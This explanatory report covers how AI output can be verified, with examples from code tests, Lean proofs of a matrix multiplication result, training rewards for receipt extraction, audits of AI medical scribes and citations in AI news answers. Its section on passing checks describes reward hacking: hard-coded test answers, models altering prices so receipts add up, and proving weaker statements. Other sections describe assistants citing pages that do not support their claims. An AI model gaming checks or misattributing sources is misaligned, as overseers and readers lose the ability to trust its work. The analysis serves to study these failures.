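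The 2026 study is larger and better controlled than a 2025 METR study, in which METR's own staff reviewed a single model's work on 18 tasks. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable because the 2025 tasks were much harder. Human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

METR doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones probably do better. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly from model to model than the test scores, but this depended on which models it included. For someone choosing a model, the gap between the two scores is the most important finding, because published scores for code usually come from tests.

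### What a proof checker settles

Tests try one input at a time, but a proof can cover infinitely many. In Lean, someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and a few basic assumptions. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof, so an unreliable model can produce a thousand attempts and the kernel will reject all those with a gap.

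The bookkeeper's function shows what this leaves to people. Somebody could prove the following statement about it:

*For every whole number n of cents, if a till prints n with a decimal point and two digits after it, the function returns n.*

The statement is true because printing the amount puts a point before the last two digits, and deleting the point restores the number. The proof covers every amount a till could print in this form, which no set of tests could do. The function still turns 27 into 27 cents, because the statement only covers amounts with two decimals. The proof is correct, but whoever wrote the statement forgot that some tills leave out the decimals.

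A file can also pass without proving much. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing step so that she can work on the rest first. It also lets her add axioms, which could include the statement she wants to prove. An audit therefore has to look for placeholders and list the axioms, but a program can do both.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two square grids of numbers, called matrices, is one of the most common operations in computing. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It must be at least 2 because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and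 Not 2*, recounts that decades of work had lowered the best known value to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. If we ignore constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices then takes about a billion operations, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

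The result has two parts. The upper bound, which OpenAI had released in October, establishes that methods can get arbitrarily close to 9/4. The lower bound establishes that no method can do better than 9/4. Running programs could never confirm the lower bound, because it covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of.

OpenAI wrote the proof in Lean as well as in a 111-page paper. It put the statement in a separate file for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a formal proof establishes exactly the given statement using only Lean's three standard axioms. Maier describes this file as short and readable. The file defines the programs the theorem covers, which may add, subtract and multiply, and counts their operations. Every output must equal the correct entry of the product for all inputs. The exponent is the lowest growth rate in the number of operations that such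 programs can approach, and the theorem is that it equals 9/4.

To know what OpenAI proved, a person has to read those definitions and decide whether they describe matrix multiplication as mathematicians understand it. If the definitions had counted additions but not multiplications, for instance, the theorem would have been about something else. She doesn't have to read the proof itself, which is 257,771 lines long, including the parts of OpenAI's library it relies on. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes rebuilding all of it and running it through two separate proof checkers, written in different programming languages. Both accepted it. The audit found no placeholders and only the three standard axioms.

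The formal proof doesn't cover some of the paper's claims. The main theorem also allows programs to divide, but this makes little difference because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems such as the ordinary fractions. The paper also gives a lower bound, n^(9/4)/2, on the number of multiplications or divisions for each size of matrix. Nobody has formalised that bound in Lean, so a reader who needs it has to rely on the written proof, which is riskier. In October, for example, OpenAI withdrew three unformalised papers in another field after someone found a sign error.

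Go Check Yourself also looked for a less obvious fault in a formal statement, which can be true only because it applies to nothing. Part of the 9/4 proof implies that any circuit able to tell whether all the items in a list are different must be larger than a certain size. That claim would be trivially true if no circuit could do this, so the auditors constructed one for every list size the claim covers and proved in Lean that it works.

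A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now assumes any proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, because they have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean. He adds that understanding the proofs may take years. The upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent took less time to understand. Within weeks, several mathematicians had found their own proofs, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, had written one up for other researchers.

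### Why checkable tasks improve faster in training

Developers also use automatic checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. At the bookkeeper's rate of $0.10 per field, having people check a million attempts at a 19-field receipt would cost $1.9 million, while a program with an answer key could do it for very little.

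In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei claims that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. Two of his five properties, checking many answers at once and ranking them from better to worse, matter little to the bookkeeper but are important here. A model learns more from each round if it gets many scores, and partial credit shows which of two wrong answers was closer. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and tries to improve on them. It has worked on puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones.

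Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have since solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular, so the lack of solved benchmarks for hard-to-check tasks could just mean that few exist. He also gives no measurements to support the word "proportional". The weaker claim, that easy checking helps training, is much safer, and the rapid progress on rebuilding programs fits it.

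### A reward for receipt fields

ReceiptBench, the benchmark of receipts, tickets and hotel bills, shows how a developer turns a check into a training signal. Wang and colleagues first trained their models to imitate the answer key. They then had each model write 16 answers per receipt and scored every field as follows:

| | Receipt has a value | Receipt has no value |
|---|---|---|
| Model returns a value | 0 to 1, depending on the match | −0.5 |
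| Model leaves the field empty | 0 | 0.3 |

The reward for a receipt is the average over its 19 fields. The penalty of 0.5 is meant to discourage invented values. The credit for correctly leaving a field empty is only 0.3 because a model given too much credit could learn to leave every field empty.

These numbers determine when guessing pays. Say the model is unsure whether a receipt has an invoice number. Let *q* be the chance that it has one, and suppose that in that case the model would read it correctly. Returning a number earns *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) on average, and leaving the field empty earns 0.3(1 − *q*). Returning a number is better when

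*q* > 0.8(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.44.

If a correct blank earned a full point, the threshold would rise to 0.6 and the model would leave more fields empty. That would still be too low for the bookkeeper. She can check a blank in a few seconds, while an undetected wrong value costs $40 at the earlier prices, so she wouldn't want a guess that is wrong 40% of the time.

The reward also doesn't penalize misreadings. If a price is on the receipt but smudged, a wrong reading earns zero, the same as a blank. Guessing can't lower the model's score, so the training gives it no reason to leave a price blank when it can't read it. A reward closer to the bookkeeper's interests would subtract points for misread values as well.

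The training did what the reward encouraged. These are the results for a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), before and after this second stage:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 0.774 | 0.795 |
| Overall precision | 0.832 | 0.879 |
| Invented invoice dates | 410 | 128 |
| Invented invoice numbers | 398 | 142 |
| Line-item precision | 0.735 | 0.766 |
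| Line-item F1 | 0.646 | 0.637 |

These figures imply that overall recall, the share of values the model found, stayed at about 0.72 or 0.73, so nearly all the improvement came from returning fewer wrong values. Recall on line items fell from about 0.58 to 0.55. The model invented fewer purchases but left out more real ones. Because a missing row is harder to notice than a wrong one, the bookkeeper might prefer the earlier version for long receipts.

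The same training lowered the overall F1 of a model with two billion parameters from 0.650 to 0.447. Its reward rose at first, then dropped sharply after about 220 training steps. Wang and colleagues think the model was too small to handle the complicated format and still write coherently. It also came from a different family than the models that improved, so size may not be the only reason. The scores made the failure obvious, so a developer could have gone back to the earlier version.

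### Passing the check without doing the task

The main objection to training on automatic checks is that the model learns to pass the check, which may not be the same as doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The three tests of the bookkeeper's function would give full marks to this version:

```
def cents(text):
    answers = {"27.00": 2700, "4.50": 450, "0.99": 99}
    return answers.get(text, 0)
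```

This version of the program stores the three expected answers and returns zero for every other amount. Developers can catch it by keeping some tests out of the training. But if all the held-back tests also use amounts with two decimals, they will catch only this version. The original will still pass, even though it fails on 27, which has no decimals.

METR's results are consistent with the objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests but didn't work properly. The study can't show whether training on tests caused this, since a model that attempts harder problems might also produce more code that is almost right.

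Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a faulty check by training models to pick out acceptable answers, using either a correct answer key or one written by a language model. When the task had a mechanical rule, such as finding words with a double letter, the model-written key lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the task was to find synonyms, it lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, though that figure is less certain because the dictionary used as the correct key leaves out some real synonyms. Accuracy fell in all six repetitions of each experiment.

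The most common fault in the model-written keys was a missing answer, so the training gave no credit for some correct answers. Reviewing the keys wouldn't have helped much, because models checking for planted errors detected wrong answers in a key six to seven times as often as missing ones.

Adding a point to the reward whenever a receipt's items add up to the total would be risky, because models already alter prices to make receipts add up, and the extra point would encourage this. Wang and colleagues mention an arithmetic reward of this kind, although their formula doesn't include one. Comparing each price with the answer key is safer during training, when there is a key.

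Formal proofs are harder to exploit in this way because the kernel rejects any false step. The weak point is the statement being proved. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, it can make the job easier by proving something weaker than the user asked for. Comparator prevents this by checking the proof against a statement in a separate file. Somebody still has to read that file, but it is short and needs to be read only once, however many proofs the model submits.

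## AI-written notes of medical visits

A doctor's note of a visit is prose, so many different versions would be acceptable, as with an essay. But it also has an original, the conversation in the consulting room. Many clinics now use an *ambient scribe*, a system that listens to the visit and drafts the note. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes how such a system works:

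1. A phone or computer records the conversation.
2. Software turns the recording into a written transcript.
3. A language model drafts a note from the transcript.
4. The doctor reviews the draft and uses it in the patient's record.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of these tools, points out that transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, while writing a note takes judgement about what to include. A twenty-minute visit may contain 3,000 words, most of which don't belong in the note, including remarks about parking and grandchildren.

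The length also makes a note harder to check than a receipt. Listening to the recording takes twenty minutes and reading the transcript takes about twelve, so doctors usually compare the draft with what they remember. The recording is also an incomplete record of the visit. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) found that therapists' notes include things nobody said aloud, such as what the therapist saw, felt or measured.

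### One visit and three faulty drafts

In this invented visit, a woman tells her doctor that she is sometimes dizzy when she stands up. He asks about allergies, and she says penicillin once gave her a rash. He lowers her blood pressure drug, ramipril, from 10 mg to 5 mg a day. An accurate note and three faulty drafts might read:

| Draft | Text |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Sometimes dizzy on standing. Penicillin allergy (rash). Reduce ramipril from 10 mg to 5 mg daily. |
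| Wrong dose | Sometimes dizzy on standing. Penicillin allergy (rash). Reduce ramipril from 10 mg to 2.5 mg daily. |
| Missing allergy | Sometimes dizzy on standing. Reduce ramipril from 10 mg to 5 mg daily. |
| Added diagnosis | Orthostatic hypotension. Penicillin allergy (rash). Reduce ramipril from 10 mg to 5 mg daily. |

The doctor has a good chance of noticing the wrong dose, because he chose the right one a few minutes earlier. If he misses it, the prescription still shows 5 mg, so the note can be checked against it. But a colleague who later renews the prescription from the note would give the patient half the intended dose.

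The doctor is less likely to notice that the patient's penicillin allergy is missing, because nothing in the draft reminds him of it. The omission may not even be a mistake, since her record may already list the allergy. But if she has just mentioned it for the first time, another doctor could prescribe her a penicillin. If the note template had a required line for allergies, the omission would show up as a blank.

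Orthostatic hypotension is a fall in blood pressure on standing up. It would explain both her dizziness and the lower dose, so the draft may look like a tidier version of what the doctor was thinking. But he didn't measure her blood pressure before and after she stood up, which he would need to do to confirm it. If he signs the draft, the next doctor will read it as an established diagnosis. Someone who checks the transcript will find the dizziness and may wrongly take it as enough support for the diagnosis.

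### An audit of three scribes

In the most detailed recent audit, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. The consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, American visits from a research collection, and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote.

A language model first searched every note for possible errors and kept the 5,898 it classified as important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed errors in 177 of the notes (31.3%).

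| Kind of error | Share of confirmed errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 33.5% | A heart test still to be booked appears as done |
| Added | 29.3% | A telephone consultation includes a physical examination |
| Omitted | 23.1% | The diagnosis the doctor gave the patient is missing |
| Misplaced or irrelevant | 7.4% | Text is under the wrong heading |
| Unclassified | 6.6% | |

The 618 findings include duplicates, and Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors. They graded 77% of the findings as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. Earlier steps had removed many minor errors, so this percentage doesn't show that most scribe errors are critical. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which would have supplied some of the names and dates they invented. Excluding name and date errors, the share of notes with an error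 falls to 24.8%.

The share of notes with an error also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. The researchers told the models to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible. When the researchers instead told one model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share rose from 27.8% to 96.5% in a sample of 115 notes. Two clinicians agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw between them, but they also thought all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were real. Doctors would therefore probably find faults in more than one note in three.

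### Why studies disagree about omissions

Omissions made up only 23% of the errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier audits they use for comparison. Much of the gap may exist because omissions are hard to confirm. The reviewing models confirmed 32.2% of the possible errors in doses and other measurements, 24.6% of the possible inventions, and 6.1% of the possible omissions. If they had confirmed omissions at the same rate as inventions, they would have confirmed about 316 instead of 78.

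A reviewer can check a dose by comparing two numbers, as with a receipt, but confirming an omission requires deciding that the missing fact belonged in the note. Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the models had dismissed 26 as unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and another ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though a doctor looking under the usual heading might miss it.

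In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026), physicians at a Californian health system rated 356 AI-drafted notes of their own patient visits from 2024. The physicians had volunteered to try an AI scribe. They counted missing information as an omission if they would have included it when writing the note themselves.

| Error | Share of drafts | What it means |
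|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | The doctor would have included it |
| Invention | 11.5% | Nobody discussed it |
| Wrong inclusion | 9.3% | Real content from the visit, but inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person |

About two thirds of the drafts had no errors, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. In one draft, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. In another, it wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and in another it left out a discussion of weight loss and fatigue.

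The physicians worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they couldn't report a missing detail that they had also forgotten. But they knew what mattered for each patient better than a model reading a transcript would. The two studies' results are closer on the same measure. Fox and colleagues confirmed an omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues found one in 18%.

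AI scribes look much better when errors are counted per sentence rather than per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025), 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They found invented content in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of the transcript sentences. If errors were independent, a thirty-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing an invention. Omissions outnumber inventions by more than the two rates suggest, because a transcript usually has many more sentences than the note. Some of the researchers work for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe.

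### Comparing scribes with people

An error rate for AI scribes doesn't show whether they write worse notes than doctors do. In a study for the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human ones higher. The gap was as large as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

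But the clinicians in that study worked from a recording, while a busy doctor usually writes from memory. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments. The scribe's notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe did better on thoroughness and organisation but slightly worse on accuracy. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle whose notes are better, and a well-organised note may score highly even if it gives the wrong dose.

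### Invented speech, then and now

Early concern about medical transcription focused on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that roughly 1% of the model's transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. Nearly 40% of these invented passages were harmful or concerning, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), which also described transcripts with imaginary medical treatments.

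Transcripts have probably improved. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six products, reviewers rated all the transcripts good or excellent, though every product left out some words. AI scribes still invent content, however. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that an orthopaedic office found serious inaccuracies in 6 of 68 AI-written notes. One note repeatedly included a three-word phrase that nobody had said.

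AI scribes still sometimes enter incorrect details when speech is unclear. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a scribe recorded a skin cream called Cetraben as cetirizine, an allergy drug. In another consultation, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies inaudibly, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

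More accurate speech recognition wouldn't prevent every error, however. One of the three scribes received written transcripts instead of audio, so its errors couldn't come from misrecognized speech, yet 21.3% of its notes had a confirmed error. The other two had errors in 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes, but speech recognition may not explain the gap because the products differ in other ways.

The people in the room can also introduce errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't catch these errors from memory, because he heard the same mistranslations.

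### What doctors change before they sign

The doctor's review is the main safeguard. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a visit for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues note that this classification depends on the review. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device.

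In the Californian pilot, physicians typically changed 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physicians found nothing wrong with two thirds of the drafts they rated, so leaving a draft untouched isn't necessarily careless. A doctor can also rewrite half a note for style and still miss an incorrect dose.

Sanmark and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, studied a scribe at a Swedish healthcare company. Of 376,596 drafts, 37% had no recorded edits. The researchers couldn't tell whether doctors had accepted those drafts, corrected them later in the patient record or thrown them away. For edited drafts, the median time from the first edit to the last was 93 seconds. This figure leaves out any reading before the first edit and includes pauses, so it doesn't reliably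 measure review time. Some of the researchers work for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe.

Doctors seem to correct drafts that sound too certain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. When clinicians reworded a passage, they added words of uncertainty to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all such words from 3,135. The most common swap replaced "likely" with "possibly". The new wording was longer on average, which left more room for words of uncertainty, so the shift towards caution may be smaller than it looks. The result still suggests that some doctors would change "orthostatic hypotension" back to "sometimes dizzy".

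None of these studies measured what share of the errors doctors catch, so the error rate in signed notes is uncertain. Researchers could measure that share by giving doctors drafts with known errors soon after a visit and counting how many errors remain in the signed notes. People defer to automated suggestions in other medical work, so it would be unwise to assume that doctors catch nearly every error.

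### Time saved and the time a full check would take

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Medical Economics (2026) reports that average writing time with one scribe, Nabla, fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds. That was a reduction of about 10% compared with the control group. The other scribe, Microsoft's DAX, did not significantly reduce writing time.

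A larger, non-randomised study compared 1,809 clinicians who had adopted scribes with 6,772 who hadn't. Using a scribe reduced documentation time by about 16 minutes in an eight-hour day, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Clinicians who used one for more than half of their visits saved more, but only 32% used one that often, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. In the Swedish study, regular users estimated a saving of 29%, but they were relying on memory and had chosen to keep using the scribe.

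These time savings are too small to allow a full check of every note. Even if a scribe saves 41 seconds per note, listening to one twenty-minute recording uses up the time saved on 29 notes. Scribes may still be worthwhile for other reasons, since both products in the randomised trial modestly reduced burnout.

The earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost gives a rough estimate of when to read the full transcript. Suppose a doctor's time costs $120 an hour and reading the transcript takes twelve minutes, so the check costs $24. Suppose also that 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, that the ordinary review catches 80% of these, and that reading the transcript would catch 90% of the rest. The extra check is then worth its cost only if an uncorrected serious error costs more than about $2,500 on average. Some errors cost far more than that, but many do no harm because a pharmacist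 or the patient notices them in time.

It makes more sense to check the parts of a note where serious errors are most common. Fox and colleagues recommend looking closely at allergies, medicines, any physical examination, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans that the note records as already carried out. Searching the transcript for "allergic" takes a few seconds and would probably have caught the missing penicillin allergy. But the doctor can do this only while the transcript exists.

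### Deleting the recording

A recording of a medical visit is sensitive because it may include remarks about relatives, money or sex that do not belong in the patient's record, and a leak would expose them in the patient's own voice. Privacy rules therefore favour *data minimisation*, keeping no more personal information than the purpose requires. Once the note is finished, it is hard to argue that the clinic still needs the whole conversation.

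NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for staff who manage patient information, allows a clinic to delete the recording and transcript after a professional has signed the summary, unless the clinic needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The Swedish scribe processes the audio as it arrives and never stores it, so the doctor has no recording to replay when reading the draft.

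Once the recording is deleted, nobody can compare the note with the conversation. If the woman in the example later has a reaction to penicillin, she may insist that she mentioned her allergy. The doctor may not remember, and the note is the only record left. The bookkeeper, by contrast, can check the original receipt when someone questions a total.

A patient may not be able to get the recording even if it still exists. A judge in Washington ruled that patients have no right to these recordings, comparing them to a doctor's handwritten notes (American Medical Association, *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*).

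Deleting recordings also makes it harder to measure how often scribes are wrong. A clinic could ask patients for permission to keep a random sample of recordings for a few months, which the exception for monitoring seems to allow. Fox and colleagues found that 115 notes were enough to estimate a scribe's error rate at roughly between 20% and 37%, but not to distinguish two products whose error rates differed by ten percentage points. Their automated review of all 565 notes cost about $530 in model calls, so storing the recordings securely may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the review.

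### Links to the transcript and automatic checks

Some AI scribes link parts of the note to the transcript passages that support them, which makes checking quicker, much as a box on a scan shows where a receipt total came from. The company Aduvera advertises such links in *Ambient Clinical Documentation for High-Fidelity Notes*. If a doctor clicks on "2.5 mg" and the transcript shows that he said "five", he can correct the dose in seconds.

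A link from "orthostatic hypotension" would lead to the patient's remark about dizziness, but the doctor would still have to decide whether that remark justified the diagnosis. The allergy missing from the note would have no link. Software could highlight everything in the transcript that the note leaves out, but that would be most of a twenty-minute conversation. Links to the transcript also can't reveal transcription errors unless the doctor can play the audio.

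Nobody seems to have published evidence on how often doctors click on these links or whether they catch more errors as a result. Clinicians extracting data from hospital records became more accurate with software that linked each value to its source, but the software also found the values for them, so the links may not explain the improvement. Makers of AI scribes could easily record the clicks. If doctors rarely use the links, the links would do little to make the signed notes more reliable.

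A second model can also check the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 pairs of notes, each with one known error. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting omissions.

They did better when the instructions told them to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the notes without one. At those rates, if 154 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would flag about 57 of them along with 52 notes that had none. The doctor would have to check 109 warnings, and the method would still miss 97 notes with an omission. Results in a real clinic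 could be worse, because the researchers found that the settings didn't carry over to notes from the commercial scribes and had to be adjusted for each scribe.

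## Answers and court filings that cite sources

As long as a clinic keeps the recording of a visit, a doctor can compare his note with it. The bookkeeper's essay on charging drivers to enter the city centre has no such original. But if the model cites its sources, she can check each cited part of the essay much as she checks a total against a receipt, but only if she opens the source.

### Splitting a paragraph into claims

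Suppose the essay contains this passage about an invented city:

*Charging drivers works. After Northport introduced a charge in 2024, traffic in the centre fell by 18% (Lee, 2025), and shops there did not lose trade (Northport Chamber of Commerce, 2025).*

To check it, she first splits it into claims that can each be true or false on their own:

1. Northport introduced a charge for driving into its centre in 2024.
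2. Traffic in the centre of Northport fell by 18% after the charge began.
3. The charge caused the fall in traffic.
4. Shops in the centre of Northport did not lose trade after the charge began.

Each claim has to make sense without the rest of the passage, so "there" becomes "in the centre of Northport". The claim about cause is easy to miss because it is only implied by the word "works". The citation beside the 18% figure seems to support that claim too, though Lee may only have counted cars.

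Two people could split the passage into different numbers of claims, which would change the error rate per claim. One false statement is 25% of four claims but 10% of ten. For a similar reason, AI scribes looked more accurate per sentence than per note.

### Four questions about each claim

The bookkeeper can then ask four questions about each claim. The times below are guesses.

| Question | What she has to do | Time |
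|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the title or open the link | 1 minute |
| Does it support the claim? | Find the relevant passage and read it | 5 minutes |
| Is it reliable? | Find out who produced it and how | 30 minutes |
| Does the answer leave out contrary evidence? | Search for other work and read it | Several hours |

Say she finds Lee's report straight away. It gives the 18% figure, but only for the morning rush hour. Over the whole day, traffic fell by 6%. The Chamber of Commerce exists too, but its evidence is a survey of forty shopkeepers. After searching all afternoon, she finds a traffic count from the ring road, where traffic rose.

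People also agree less as the questions get harder. Anyone who looks for Lee's report will agree that it exists. Most people would call the 18% misleading, though some might defend it as a loose summary. Whether forty shopkeepers are enough depends on the reader's standards. Whether an essay about the centre should mention the ring road is a matter of judgement, as is what belongs in a medical note.

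The time needed to check citations adds up in long documents. Some AI tools search the web for several minutes and return a research report with dozens of citations. Suppose a report has 100 citations, and 95 of them support their claims. At five minutes each, a reader would need more than eight hours to check them all and find the five that don't. If she checked 20 at random, it would still take an hour and forty minutes, and there would be about a one-in-three chance that she found none of the five.

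### A correct number in a wrong claim

A source can exist and contain the right number without supporting the claim. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) write that manual data entry can be up to 2,958% more error-prone than "fully automated alternatives", citing Barchard and Pace. In Barchard and Pace's experiment, students typed data and checked it in different ways.

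A search for the title finds the cited paper in seconds, and the number is in its abstract. But the number comes from comparing people who checked their typing by eye with people who typed everything twice. Both methods are manual, and Barchard and Pace tested no automated one, so their experiment can't show how much better or worse an automated method would be.

A program that looks up titles would accept this citation, and so would one that searches the abstract for the number, if it ignores the comma. A reader could find the problem in about a minute by reading the abstract, but nothing in the sentence would prompt her to check.

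A later study from the same laboratory found a far smaller gap between the two methods, so even an accurate description of the 2,958% figure would need a caveat. The mistake doesn't affect Gómez and Sánchez's own results, which come from testing two models on 2,400 invoices, but it could spread if other authors take the figure from the paper's introduction.

### AI assistants answering questions about the news

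*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, describes one of the largest tests of AI answers that cite sources. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the 2,709 answers.

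The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. If minor problems count too, the share rises to 81%. These were the main kinds, and one answer could have several:

| Significant problem | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule to a German news programme, but the cited page didn't contain it |
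| Accuracy | 20% | ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope five weeks after his death |
| Missing context | 14% | Gemini explained how long Putin had been president without mentioning the constitutional changes that kept him in office |
| Opinion given as fact | 6% | Copilot presented a politician's praise of NATO as a fact |

Of Gemini's answers, 72% had a significant sourcing problem and 42% had no link to a specific page. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant sourcing problem falls from 31% to 18%. Gemini often credited a claim to the broadcaster named in the prompt without linking to anything that broadcaster had published. The EBU and BBC suggest that asking Gemini to use the broadcaster's reporting may have caused this, in which case ordinary users would see it less often.

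Some links led to pages that had never existed, and others worked but had nothing to do with the question. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from a Belgian broadcaster and used three. The rest included one on first-class train seats and one on a 2012 mumps outbreak. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations", because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

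A citation that doesn't support its claim can make more work for the reader than no citation. ChatGPT gave a Swiss broadcaster a detailed answer about Chinese exports, but many of its figures were in neither of the sources it cited. The figures could still have been right. To find out, the journalist would have had to search elsewhere after reading both sources.

Quotations should be the easiest claims to check, because a reader can search the cited page for the exact words. Yet 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader's remark about a pay cut of up to £8,000, keeping the figure but rewriting most of the other words. It also supplied two quotations that the BBC couldn't find anywhere.

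The share of answers with problems varied widely with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The number of host countries is a single fact that anyone can look up, while the trade war was changing week by week and people disagree about what counts as starting one.

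These results describe assistants that are now well out of date and were already improving quickly. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, even though the BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and only free versions in the second. The later questions were probably easier, though, because they were less likely to concern breaking news. The broadcasters also want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, so they benefit from showing that the companies misuse it. They describe errors specifically enough for others to check, but they decided themselves which problems counted as significant.

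The EBU and BBC don't appear to have repeated the study in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results. It also reports that 10% of people in a large international survey now use chatbots for news.

Most users probably don't check the answers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. For the rest, a link may make an answer more convincing without making them more likely to find an error.

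### Answers with no source to open

If an answer cites nothing, the reader has to find her own source for every claim, and she depends more on the model admitting when it doesn't know. The assistants in the news study rarely did so, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round.

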